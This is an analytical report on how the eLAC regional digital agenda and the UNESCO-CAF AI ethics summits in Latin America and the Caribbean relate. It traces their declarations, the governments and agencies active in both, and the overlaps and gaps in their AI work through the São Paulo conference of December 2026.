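# How the eLAC digital agenda and the UNESCO-CAF AI ethics summits relate in Latin America and the Caribbean

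## What are the two processes, and who runs each?

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean negotiate policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in two separate series of ministerial meetings. The first is eLAC, a regional digital agenda that ministers have renewed since 2005. It covers topics ranging from rural broadband to electronic signatures, and AI has recently become a leading priority. Its secretariat is the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish), the United Nations' regional commission in Santiago, Chile. The second is a series of summits on the ethics of AI, which began in 2023. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the region's development bank, support the summits, and a different government hosts each one.

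### eLAC: origins and cycle

eLAC came out of the UN's early debates about the internet and development. In 1999 the UN Economic and Social Council decided to devote its high-level meetings of the following year to development in the age of information technology. Brazil and ECLAC called the region's governments together in response, and in July 2000, according to ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean*, they approved the Florianópolis Declaration on using these technologies for development.

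eLAC grew out of the region's preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The region's governments met before each part to agree on a common position. In the Bávaro Declaration of 2003, they raised internet governance and open-source software, which nobody had yet brought into the summit process. In the Rio Commitment of 2005, they attached a plan of action for the region itself, eLAC2007.

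Each eLAC agenda is named for the year it is due to end. The early agendas, eLAC2007, eLAC2010 and eLAC2015, had terms of different lengths, and in Montevideo in 2013 ministers adopted a work plan for the rest of eLAC2015's term instead of a new agenda. They approved eLAC2018 in Mexico City in 2015. Since the 2018 conference in Cartagena de Indias, they have met every two years, online in 2020 under Ecuador's presidency, in Montevideo in 2022, in Santiago in 2024 and in São Paulo in 2026. At each conference they replace the current agenda with a new one, which makes the names easy to mix up. Honduras's telecommunications regulator, CONATEL, called the São Paulo meeting the "eLAC2026" conference, although ministers met there to replace eLAC2026.

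### How eLAC works between conferences

The eLAC process has four levels, according to ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024), the official text of the agenda from the Santiago conference.

- The Ministerial Conference is the highest decision-making body. It judges whether governments have met the agreed objectives, and it can change the follow-up machinery.
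- The Presiding Officers are the elected governments that steer eLAC until the next conference. They supervise its activities, approve working groups, draw up a programme of work and represent the agenda in other international forums.
- Focal points are the institution or person that each country names as its contact. They arrange the country's representation at meetings and find people to coordinate the working groups.
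- Working groups take on a specific task under a coordinator, with members whom the countries choose.

The rules provide for eight Presiding Officers, two from each of four subregions: the Andean countries, Central America and Mexico, the Southern Cone, and the Caribbean. But *eLAC Begins a New Stage Centered on Concrete Actions and Projects* (2024), ECLAC's press release on the Santiago conference, lists only seven. Chile took the chair, and the six vice-chairs were Uruguay, Brazil, Peru, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, and Trinidad and Tobago. The list includes neither Mexico nor any country on the Central American isthmus. The Presiding Officers can allow companies, technical bodies, international organisations and civil society groups to sit in as observers.

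ECLAC's formal tasks are to support the chair, help organise the working groups, produce studies and indicators, and prepare the conferences. It also runs a data platform, the Digital Development Observatory, and a Policy Lab that it launched at the 2024 conference to develop methods for designing digital policy. A separate Measurement Commission tracks progress towards the objectives.

ECLAC probably has more influence than that list suggests, because it stays on when the officers' terms end every two years. It also brings its own position document to the conference, and governments take up ideas from it in what they adopt. The 2024 document was about three "development traps" that ECLAC says hold the region back: low growth, high inequality and weak institutions. The same three traps appear in the opening pages of eLAC2026 as the problem the agenda is meant to address.

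### The São Paulo conference

The tenth conference took place in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026. ECLAC organised it with Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation. Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026), a preview of the meeting, lists eight working sessions. Three have AI in the title, and they cover AI for productive transformation, AI and democracy, and AI governance. ECLAC's position document for the conference was about how the region can keep more of the value that AI creates.

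Governments adopted the new agenda, eLAC2028, on the closing day. It has 36 objectives, compared with 38 in eLAC2026. *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report on the site of the Chilean broadcaster 24 Horas, calls it the "Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda" for Latin America and the Caribbean. The preview a week earlier used "Digital Agenda", as did eLAC2026. If the longer title is official, AI is now in the agenda's name, two years after it shared one of six headings.

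Twenty-four countries approved the agenda and Brazil took over the chair from Chile, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Attendance seems to have barely changed since the Santiago meeting, where ECLAC counted 23 countries from the region among the 41 present. Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 sovereign states, so about a quarter of them had no part in the decision.

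### The AI ethics summits

The ministers at the ethics summits start from an existing global text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. It sets out values such as human dignity and environmental protection, derives principles such as transparency and human oversight from them, and covers the policy areas in which governments should act, such as data, education and health. UNESCO based a questionnaire on it, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which a government can use to check how well its laws, institutions and skills equip it to apply the Recommendation. Since the general principles are largely agreed beforehand, the summits deal with how to put them into effect in the region, whereas an eLAC conference has to settle a list of regional objectives every two years.

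UNESCO contributes that text and advice on applying it. CAF, which began as the Andean countries' development bank and now lends to governments across the region, supports the summits with UNESCO. The host government convenes the meeting, and each declaration so far has been named after the host's capital. Chile hosted the first summit in Santiago in October 2023, Uruguay the second in Montevideo in October 2024, and the Dominican Republic the third in Santo Domingo in June 2026. The gaps of twelve and twenty months suggest that the timing depends a good deal on who is ready to host.

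A regional working group provides continuity between the summits. Governments created it in the 2023 Santiago AI declaration, and Chile led it at the start. The group was provisional at that stage, and a planned intergovernmental council on AI was meant to be more lasting. In Santo Domingo, governments made the working group itself permanent. They also adopted a roadmap for 2026–2027 and tasked the group with monitoring it.

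The term "working group" means different things in the two processes. In eLAC, it is a team set up for a single task, and the Presiding Officers must approve it. In the summit process, it is the standing body, and its role is closer to that of eLAC's Presiding Officers.

### Colombia's summit in Cartagena

Colombia held a separate ministerial summit on AI in Cartagena in August 2024, with 17 countries, two months before the Montevideo ethics summit. It was not part of the UNESCO-CAF series, in which Montevideo counts as the second meeting and Santo Domingo as the third, and it is unclear whether UNESCO or CAF had any formal role. Nor was it an eLAC meeting, although eLAC's ministers had met in Cartagena in 2018. Including the eLAC conference in Santiago that November, the region's governments had three ministerial meetings dealing with AI within about four months.

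### Dates and duplicate names

Both processes name declarations after the host city, and both have met in Santiago and Montevideo, so "Santiago Declaration" can mean either of two texts and "Montevideo Declaration" any of three. ECLAC's report on the 2022 eLAC conference in Montevideo contains one of these, "Building together in the digital age", and its report on the 2024 eLAC conference in Santiago contains another. The dates are also easy to confuse, because the ethics summits met in the same cities in the opposite order, in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024.

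| Date | Process | Place | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | eLAC | Rio de Janeiro | Rio Commitment, with eLAC2007 |
| 2013 | eLAC | Montevideo | Montevideo Declaration (eLAC, 2013), with a work plan for 2013–2015 |
| November 2022 | eLAC | Montevideo | Montevideo Declaration (eLAC, 2022), with eLAC2024 |
| October 2023 | AI ethics summit | Santiago | 2023 Santiago AI declaration |
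| August 2024 | Colombia's own summit | Cartagena | Cartagena declaration on AI |
| October 2024 | AI ethics summit | Montevideo | 2024 Montevideo AI declaration |
| November 2024 | eLAC | Santiago | 2024 Santiago eLAC declaration, with eLAC2026 |
| June 2026 | AI ethics summit | Santo Domingo | Santo Domingo Declaration, with a roadmap for 2026–2027 |
| December 2026 | eLAC | São Paulo | eLAC2028 |

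### Legal force, and who attends

These texts are political commitments, not treaties, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. The objectives of eLAC2026 open with verbs such as "support", "foster" and "encourage". It has some numerical targets, such as doubling the share of the population with 5G coverage from 36% in 2023, but these are for the region as a whole, so no single government is accountable for missing them. The conference can evaluate results and revise the agenda, but the follow-up rules provide for no penalties. The UNESCO Recommendation is also voluntary, although member states have agreed to report to UNESCO on what they do with it, which is a real but light obligation. A summit declaration that builds on the Recommendation cannot make it more binding.

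eLAC draws heavily on officials who run telecommunications and digital policy. Chile's undersecretary of telecommunications spoke for the host at the close of the 2024 conference, and Honduras sent the head of its telecoms regulator to speak in São Paulo. The ethics summits lean more towards science ministries and digital government agencies. Chile's science ministry hosted in 2023, and Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, hosted in 2024. The two groups overlap, since Brazil's science ministry co-organised the latest eLAC conference. But in a country like Chile, where different ministries have been responsible for the two processes, the government has to do some of the work of keeping them consistent itself.

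The two processes overlap considerably at the government level. Chile, Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, the three hosts of the ethics summits, were all among eLAC's Presiding Officers from November 2024 until the São Paulo conference, as was Colombia, the host in Cartagena.

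## Do the two processes refer to each other or work together?

Ministers at the AI ethics summits have mentioned eLAC, but when many of the same governments met as eLAC in 2024, they did not mention the summits by name. In practice, the two processes seem to be linked by a few governments that are active in both, especially Uruguay's. Governments did not create a joint body or schedule a joint meeting in any of the 2023 and 2024 declarations.

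### Cross-references in the texts

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the outcome of the first ethics summit, does not mention eLAC or ECLAC by name. In it, ministers took the UNESCO Recommendation as their reference point and agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the new regional working group for two years. They also credited CAF with invigorating the region's "digital agenda". Given the omission of both names, this is probably a general phrase rather than a reference to eLAC.

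eLAC came up ten months later, at Colombia's own summit. MinTIC's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), which Colombia's ministry of information and communications technologies published, is the earliest of these texts to name both processes. The 17 governments praised the first ethics summit and its working group and looked ahead to the meeting in Montevideo. They then introduced their commitments by noting the progress made in eLAC and the importance of not duplicating efforts. They also acknowledged the support of six organisations for the Cartagena meeting, including UNESCO, CAF and ECLAC. Cuba entered a reservation to that paragraph because some of the organisations do not represent every country in the region, so even a line of thanks can cost a text its consensus.

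The most direct reference to eLAC is in the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the outcome of the second ethics summit. In the operative part, which records what governments decided, ministers undertook to continue the regional process while "ensuring coordination and convergence, where appropriate," with initiatives such as eLAC and Red Gealc, the region's network of e-government agencies. "Where appropriate" lets each government decide when to coordinate, and the paragraph sets no deadline and puts nobody in charge. Ministers did assign other tasks in the same declaration. They told the working group to draft its own terms of reference and coordinate the roadmap, and they accepted an offer from UNESCO and CAF to serve as its technical secretary.

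In Santo Domingo, governments gave a permanent working group the task of coordinating with other regional and international networks, among other duties, according to the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), a summary by an analyst at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The summary does not mention eLAC or ECLAC, and "networks" could refer to many things.

We could not check the Montevideo roadmap, the full Santo Domingo Declaration, or eLAC2028 and its São Paulo declaration for cross-references. The Deutsche Welle story that 24 Horas carried on the adoption of eLAC2028 does not mention the ethics summits, UNESCO or CAF, but a short news report is weak evidence of what a text with 36 objectives contains.

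| Text | Reference to the other process | ECLAC, UNESCO and CAF | Task that would link the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Santiago AI declaration | None | UNESCO and CAF, in the preamble and the decisions | None |
| Cartagena declaration (2024) | Names both: the summits in the introduction and a governance paragraph, eLAC in the lead-in to the commitments | All three, in an acknowledgement | None for any body; a general wish to avoid duplication |
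| 2024 Montevideo AI declaration | Names eLAC in an operative paragraph | UNESCO and CAF, in the preamble and operative paragraphs | Coordination "where appropriate", with nobody in charge |
| Montevideo roadmap (2024) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| 2024 Santiago eLAC declaration | None by name; "joint efforts" on AI in the preamble | ECLAC, in the preamble and an operative paragraph; unnamed development banks in an operative paragraph | None |
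| eLAC2026 | None by name; one objective on joining AI initiatives | ECLAC, as secretariat | A general mandate for the Presiding Officers to represent eLAC elsewhere |
| Santo Domingo Declaration (2026) | None in the OECD's summary; full text not checked | UNESCO and CAF, as supporters | The working group coordinates with other "networks" |
| eLAC2028 and São Paulo declaration (2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

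### A close reading of the 2024 Santiago eLAC declaration

eLAC's ministers met in Santiago five weeks after the Montevideo summit. The text they adopted, ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), has a long preamble followed by seven numbered resolutions. AI governance comes up only in the preamble. There the ministers bear in mind the "joint efforts" of the region's countries to foster sound governance of AI, and they recognise "the steps taken towards a framework for cooperation" on its development.

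This commits governments to very little, because it is in the preamble, which records what they had in mind when making the decisions that follow. The ministers recognised steps already taken without identifying who took them or where, and "a framework" could be any framework. The Spanish original, ECLAC's *Declaración de Santiago* (2024), is just as vague, with an indefinite article in *un marco de colaboración*.

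The most obvious candidate for those steps is the roadmap that ministers had just approved in Montevideo, but Colombia's summit in August and eLAC's own work would also fit. According to ECLAC's *Report of the Ninth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2025), Virginia Pardo of AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, told the same conference that eLAC's working groups, including one on AI, had furthered regional cooperation. A delegate could therefore have approved the sentence without knowing about the ethics summits. A government that disliked the Montevideo roadmap could also have approved it and later denied endorsing the roadmap.

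Timing is unlikely to explain the omission. In the next clause, ministers took note of the Global Digital Compact, by name and date. The UN had adopted this agreement on digital cooperation only eleven days before the Montevideo summit opened. Ministers also thanked Uruguay for chairing eLAC from 2022 to 2024, but did not mention the AI summit it had hosted the month before.

Differences in membership may partly explain the omission. ECLAC's report lists 22 countries from the region at the conference (its press release counted 23). Six of them are not among the 20 signatories of the 2023 Santiago AI declaration listed in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023): Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Bolivia, Grenada, Panama, and Trinidad and Tobago. Naming the summits would have meant asking those six to acknowledge a process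 they had not joined at the start. But membership does not fully explain the omission, because 13 of the 17 governments behind the Cartagena declaration, including Panama's, were also in Santiago, and three months earlier they had named both processes in one text.

ECLAC's *Draft Santiago Declaration* (2024), a version from the same day, has two commas in a row in its sentence on AI, just before the part about the cooperation framework. Someone may have deleted a phrase there, perhaps one containing a name, but the extra comma may equally be a typing error. Nothing else in the draft supports either explanation.

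Ministers mentioned development banks separately, in the third resolution. They recognised the part that companies, civil society, the technical community and development banks had played in drafting eLAC2026, and invited all four groups to help carry it out. CAF is a development bank, but so is the Inter-American Development Bank. The invitation includes no funding, project or deadline, and it does not commit banks to act or governments to work with any particular bank. It does not cover UNESCO, which is a UN agency and belongs to none of the four groups. ECLAC, by contrast, has its own resolution, in which ministers call its work vital to the continuity of the process.

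Governments made a political commitment to eLAC2026 and to further cooperation within it. One of its objectives is for them to take part in "global, regional and national initiatives" on AI. A government could fairly count its work in the ethics summits towards that objective, but it could also meet the objective without attending any of them.

### The same governments, and sometimes the same offices

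The two processes overlapped most clearly in late 2024, when Chile and Uruguay in effect exchanged leadership roles. Uruguay was still chairing eLAC when it hosted the Montevideo summit in October, where ministers asked it to take over the regional working group from Chile. In November, eLAC's ministers elected Chile to succeed Uruguay as chair of the Presiding Officers. Uruguay therefore led both processes for five weeks. That probably helps explain why the Montevideo declaration is the one that mentions eLAC in its operative part, although the reverse did not happen when Chile hosted eLAC.

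In Uruguay, a single agency, AGESIC, was involved in both processes. Five weeks after it hosted the Montevideo summit, Pardo, who runs its information society department, led Uruguay's delegation to the eLAC conference and reported on what eLAC had done under Uruguay's chairmanship. The people who had just finished the summit's regional AI roadmap almost certainly knew about the eLAC agenda.

Chile split the work between its science ministry and its ministry of transport and telecommunications, but the split was less strict than a list of organisers suggests. The foreign ministry helped prepare the 2023 summit, and the foreign minister headed Chile's delegation to the 2024 eLAC conference. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, spoke there on the panel about governance and AI. All three ministries were therefore represented at the conference, so Chile could easily have proposed a line about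 the summits, but there is no record of whether anyone did.

The Dominican Republic's case is closer to Chile's. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports that the 20 countries at the Montevideo summit in October 2024 unanimously chose the country to host the next one. A month later, eLAC's ministers elected it a vice-chair, a post it still held when the third summit opened in June 2026. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the government's technology office, OGTIC, convened that summit with UNESCO and CAF. OGTIC had sent three officials to the eLAC conference in 2024, but the Dominicans who spoke on the panels there were leaders of the telecoms regulator, INDOTEL.

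Colombia used the same ministry and minister for both processes. Mauricio Lizcano hosted the Cartagena summit in August 2024 and spoke at the eLAC conference that November. Brazil, eLAC's chair from December 2026, signed the 2023 Santiago AI declaration but has not hosted an ethics summit.

With this kind of overlap, an official who takes part in both processes can warn colleagues about a clash or reuse wording that worked. But that depends on individuals, who change jobs, and on communication between ministries. It also gives nobody the authority to decide, for example, that eLAC will drop a project because the summits' working group is already doing it. Organised coordination would need at least a named contact on each side and an agreed way of dividing the work.

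### Attendance and formal arrangements

UNESCO and CAF both attended the 2024 eLAC conference. UNESCO sent the officer in charge of its regional office and two staff with education-related job titles, none of whom spoke on a panel. CAF's coordinator for digital affairs, Mauricio Agudelo, spoke in the session on cooperation and strategic partnerships, which would have been the natural place to discuss the ethics summits. ECLAC's account of the session covers the European Union's digital alliance with the region, German aid projects, data protection and the regional internet governance forum, but not the summits. Agudelo may well have raised them, since an official summary leaves a lot out.

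It is less clear whether ECLAC takes part in the ethics summits. It was not among the organisers, but its staff may have attended as guests or speakers. The best evidence that all three organisations supported the same ministerial meeting on AI is the acknowledgement in the Cartagena declaration, but that meeting belonged to neither series. MinTIC's programme for the meeting, *Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe por la Inteligencia Artificial*, lists UNESCO's regional director as moderator of the ministerial round table, and the head of OGTIC and Chile's deputy science minister as participants. An AGESIC manager was due to speak just before the round table.

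None of the 2023 and 2024 declarations mentions a written agreement between ECLAC, UNESCO and CAF, or a joint working group of the two processes. The organisations could still have an understanding that ministers saw no need to mention.

eLAC's rules already allow for a closer link. The Presiding Officers can send somebody to another forum on eLAC's behalf after consulting all the members, and the working groups have a general brief to build ties with other organisations. Organisations that sit with the Presiding Officers as observers also help design and monitor the programme of activities, as ECLAC explains on its page about eLAC. If UNESCO or CAF took such a seat, and the regional working group invited ECLAC in return, the two processes would have a standing channel without any new institution. On the summits' side, the permanent working group now has its own instruction to coordinate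 with others. Governments also committed to a ministerial summit every year, as SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports, which would give the two sides regular occasions to use such a channel if they keep to it.

People close to the summits were still asking for that link in mid-2026. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026) collects the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations, some of which met during the Santo Domingo summit. The organisations recommended tying regional projects on computing power, data and talent to existing frameworks such as eLAC, to avoid duplication and keep the work going when outside funding ends. Their chart of the region's strengths and weaknesses lists the ethics summits as an internal strength and eLAC as an external opportunity.

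## Who does what on AI, and where are the overlaps and gaps?

Governments have agreed to do similar things on most AI topics through eLAC and the summits. The exceptions are broadband and digital signatures, which the summits don't address, and AI's environmental costs, which eLAC2026 omits. On these topics, the work divides roughly into infrastructure, productivity and the digital state for eLAC, and ethics and rights for the summits. The two differ more consistently in what they produce. eLAC sets broad objectives, supported by ECLAC's permanent data and tools, while the summits commission short lists of studies, guides and courses, mostly due within a year.

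### The objectives and the roadmaps side by side

Ministers in Montevideo approved the summits' first work plan, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024). It has eleven products under five headings and lists eLAC among the initiatives to align with. Governments meeting in Santo Domingo kept essentially the same five headings for 2026–2027, as the OECD summary shows. eLAC2026 has a section on AI and emerging technologies (objectives 10 to 15), but several of its other 32 objectives also bear on AI.

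| Summit pillar | Examples from the two roadmaps | Closest eLAC2026 objectives | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Map of the region's AI rules; method for drafting new ones; disinformation group | 10, 29 | Large |
| Talent and the future of work | AI literacy framework; workshops for government leaders | 12, 20, 25, 26 | Large |
| Vulnerable groups | Guide and online course on gender; study of racism and AI in public security | 27, 28, 30 | Partial: eLAC2026 has nothing on racism |
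| Environment | Study of AI's use of water and power; guide to AI for disaster risk | 11 | Small: eLAC2026 covers only AI's uses |
| Infrastructure | Study of demand for high-performance computing; data infrastructure standard | 3, 19, 37 | Large on computing and data, none on broadband |

eLAC's objective 10 is the clearest counterexample to the simple division. Under it, governments are to write AI guidelines and regulations that prioritize human rights, equity and privacy and reduce bias, and a summit declaration could say the same. Five weeks earlier, in Montevideo, ministers had planned a method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance. The two fit together fairly well, since a ministry could use the summits' method to write the rules that objective 10 calls for.

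But ECLAC also works on ethics itself. *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC*, a slide presentation by Marco Llinás Vargas, who heads ECLAC's productive development division, describes a guide for public bodies that want to use AI. The guide, which the slides list under eLAC's AI working group, has three phases and ten steps. It is meant to turn ethical principles into decisions that an auditor can check, and officials using it have to compare AI with non-AI alternatives. CAF has a third guide, on designing national AI policy. The three guides cover different tasks (regulating AI, running an AI project and planning a strategy), so they need not compete, although an official in a small ministry might not know which to read first.

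The summits' infrastructure pillar overlaps with ECLAC's work. In the first roadmap, ministers commissioned a study of the region's demand for high-performance computing, the large machines needed to train and run advanced AI. The study was to cover existing initiatives, shared use of computing centres and ways to pay for them. In São Paulo, ECLAC presented a report on high-performance computing in Latin America and the opportunities for cooperation, one of five documents that 24 Horas lists. ECLAC's report starts from the state of the art rather than from demand, but the questions about sharing are nearly the same.

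Both processes also cover skills. The summits planned a framework for AI literacy and a series of workshops for government leaders, while ECLAC has a regional framework of digital competencies and a training school. Neither process goes far on work itself. Luciana Benotti, a language-model researcher at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, warns in *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* that AI is worsening the exploitation of workers and making junior technology jobs harder to get. She calls this a human rights issue that needs regional coordination. eLAC2026 has a general line on workers' rights in the digital economy, and ECLAC has a tool for estimating AI's effects on the labour market. The outputs listed in the OECD summary include nothing on working conditions.

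The division does hold for the environment, and this could cause trouble. eLAC2026 treats AI as a means of protecting the environment and has no objective on the resources AI uses. In the summits' first roadmap, governments planned to study AI's water and electricity use and its greenhouse gas emissions. Llinás Vargas told the news agency EFE during the São Paulo conference that cheap, clean energy gives the region an advantage in attracting data centres. If eLAC promotes data centres while the summits study their environmental effects, somebody has to consider both before a government signs a contract.

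eLAC also has parts of the agenda largely to itself. Objectives 14 and 15 are about adopting emerging technologies such as quantum computing and sharing AI models and data on open standards, and neither has a direct counterpart among the summits' first eleven products. The digital state is less exclusive to eLAC than it seems, though. In October 2026 more than 20 countries reached a separate agreement on cross-border digital identity and on making government systems work together, as Acento's *Más de 20 países acuerdan impulsar la transformación digital desde Santo Domingo* (2026) reports.

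Press reports describe eLAC2028's 36 objectives only in general terms, as a way to build the conditions for AI infrastructure and to deal with the economic and social changes that AI brings. The conference programme suggests that the overlap has grown. Three of the eight sessions that Sociedad Noticias lists were on digital rights and inclusion, AI and democracy, and AI governance, which the summits also cover. The programme doesn't show what the objectives contain, but ministers probably did not spend that much of a two-day meeting on topics they meant to leave to another process.

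### Disinformation: one problem, two approaches

Objective 29 of eLAC2026 covers disinformation, alongside radicalisation and violent extremism. Governments agreed to make people more resilient to disinformation through education, including on the media and human rights, and to establish mechanisms that stop false, harmful and illegal content from spreading. The objective doesn't mention AI or elections and has no target.

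The summits' plans are narrower. In the first roadmap, governments agreed to convene a subgroup of the national institutions involved to exchange good practices and develop joint initiatives against disinformation amplified by AI, especially around elections. In Santo Domingo they agreed to set up a Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence, with technical experts, academics and representatives of international organisations. The group is to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop practical tools. The roadmap also includes a rapid-response playbook for handling incidents. It is unclear whether the new group replaces the earlier subgroup, or how much that subgroup did.

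eLAC's long-term work and the summits' emergency planning would complement each other if a fabricated recording of a candidate spread three days before an election. A government that has followed objective 29 may have taught media literacy for years and may have a legal procedure for removing content. But the objective doesn't set out who should check the recording, contact the platforms and tell the public that afternoon. A good playbook would settle those decisions in advance, and a regional group could warn neighbouring countries about the technique.

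eLAC and the summits could also disagree about how to handle false content. A mechanism for stopping it gives somebody the power to decide what is false, and a government could abuse that power against its critics. UNESCO works on press freedom and media literacy, so the summits' specialists may well be more cautious about removing content than a ministry applying objective 29. With a session on AI and democracy in São Paulo, eLAC's working group on AI could also take up false content, and the region would then have two groups advising on it.

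Benotti says there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in what generative models produce, and that nobody working in AI knows how to solve this. If so, a playbook that depends on an automatic detector will fail, and most of the playbook's value will lie in procedure. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, argues for the group on the grounds that frequent elections and heavy use of social networks are increasing the region's exposure, which UNESCO considers a direct threat to human rights and the quality of democracy. The two positions are compatible because Burbano's case does not depend on detection, and together they are a reason to test the playbook in an exercise before an election.

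### Digital sovereignty

The two processes differ most in how they treat digital sovereignty. It comes up once in eLAC2026, at the end of objective 19, as a reason to develop computing capacity. Two years later it was the first session topic in São Paulo, and TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028* (2026) calls it the new agenda's regional priority in its headline. According to La Estrella de Panamá, the aim is for the region to produce value of its own rather than only consume technology.

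For Llinás Vargas, digital sovereignty means that countries have more power to decide, making informed choices when they buy technology and using several suppliers to avoid depending on any one. Countries that host data centres should also have some room to manage the data inside, as 24 Horas reports. This is a fairly modest version of sovereignty. Llinás Vargas does not think the region needs to be present at every stage of the AI supply chain, and sees its best chances in applications that raise productivity, such as those in farming.

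Latin America and the Caribbean accounts for 14% of global visits to AI tools but receives only 1.12% of world investment in AI, according to index figures in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital* (2026). Visits are a crude measure of use, since one person trying a free chatbot counts the same as a company redesigning its production. Still, a gap this large makes it understandable that ECLAC, which focuses on productivity, took up the issue.

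Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, says the word "sovereignty" does not appear in the Santo Domingo agreement. In Lecumberry's view, sovereignty implies using knowledge generated by and for the region. The word is also absent from the 2024–2025 roadmap, but both roadmaps cover part of the idea. In the earlier one, governments wanted more computing power so that the region could develop AI for its own needs, and the new one includes a regional data infrastructure standard. Lecumberry's criticism is strongest on dependence on foreign suppliers and bargaining with them, which ECLAC emphasises but none of the listed products addresses. Burbano, speaking to the same outlet, did not address sovereignty directly, but wanted the benefits of AI to be shared fairly and the roadmap to work for countries with very different infrastructure, laws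 and institutions.

### Data, tools and money

ECLAC has the larger permanent operation. Its Digital Development Observatory covers all 33 countries of the region with more than 83 indicators, 15 of them on AI, according to Llinás Vargas. Some of its data series go back over ten years, so a ministry can see whether a gap is closing. ECLAC's Policy Lab builds tools for officials, such as a model of digital maturity for companies and a simulator for planning an economy's digitalisation. It also supports sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms try something new under supervision. ECLAC's training school has separate programmes for Latin America and the Caribbean.

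The Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) scores how ready countries are for AI. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads it, ECLAC publishes it, and the 2025 edition covers 19 countries, according to CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Executive Summary*. The index has three parts: enabling factors; innovation, development and adoption; and governance and regulation. The first edition, in 2023, set a baseline for enabling factors, the second focused more on adoption, and the third stresses adoption and human capital, according to CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025. Key Findings* (2026).

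ILIA is also one of the few things the two processes already share. The summits' first roadmap cites it as evidence that the region invests too little in computing. CENIA and CAF are partners in UNESCO's new regional observatory on AI in education, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches regional observatory on AI in education*. This gives the region a second observatory beside ECLAC's, but the new one is for teachers and education ministries and is meant to support both policy and classroom-tested uses of AI.

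Governments use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a questionnaire, to examine themselves against the UNESCO Recommendation, whereas ILIA lets them compare their scores with their neighbours'. A country that scores well in ILIA on talent and investment could still do badly on giving people a way to challenge an automated decision, for example. The two are therefore worth reading together, and there is little reason to merge them. In the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), ministers said they wanted every country to complete the UNESCO assessment so that the region would have a common diagnosis.

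CAF provides the funding. It plans to put more than US$12 billion over five years, or about US$2.4 billion a year, into projects with significant digital components, according to Diario Libre's *CAF anuncia financiamiento de US$12,000 millones para transformación digital en América Latina* (2026). The money is for public-sector capacity, technological infrastructure and the adoption of AI. The total could presumably include hospital or transport projects with a large digital part, and much of the spending could serve eLAC's connectivity objectives just as well, so it is not a budget for the summits' roadmap.

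### What neither process covers well

Neither eLAC2026 nor the first summit roadmap includes a budget. In eLAC2026, governments agreed to secure adequate resources for digital policy without stating an amount or a source. The roadmap promises financial support from UNESCO and CAF, also without an amount, and the OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo text mentions no sum either. This doesn't matter much for a gender course or a playbook, which are cheap, but it matters more for shared computing centres, for which the summits have so far planned studies and workshops.

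The summits set more specific deadlines than eLAC2026, whose objectives have no individual deadlines, only a set of regional targets for 2026. In the first roadmap, governments gave themselves twelve months for most products and longer for guidelines on the data used to train algorithms. The working group was to check progress twice a year. Governments set a twelve-month horizon again in Santo Domingo. The Dominican Republic chairs the group for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026), so it is clear which government leads the work.

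Only one of those targets is about AI, and it is for six countries to rank as "pioneers" in ILIA, up from three in 2023. It is a weak target, because the region could meet it while most countries made no progress. At least 14 of the region's 33 countries are outside the index and cannot count towards the target, and because the index has changed between editions, a country could move up partly because CENIA measured something different. There is no target for companies' use of AI or for the productivity gains that eLAC is supposed to promote. Yet *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA* (2026), published in Jornal de Brasília three days after the São Paulo conference, reported that ECLAC itself says the region is missing its chance to use AI to escape low productivity.

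UNESCO's standard for success is harder to meet than the summits' plans. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) presents the Santo Domingo outcome as agreement on "concrete priorities". Burbano says UNESCO cares more about how many countries turn the commitments into public policy than about the number of documents. This is the right test, but in the first roadmap governments told the working group to track products, most of which are documents. To match Burbano's test, the roadmap would need a target number of countries and a date. A regional position paper from Globethics (2026) proposes judging technology by its contribution to equity, which would require indicators that neither process has adopted.

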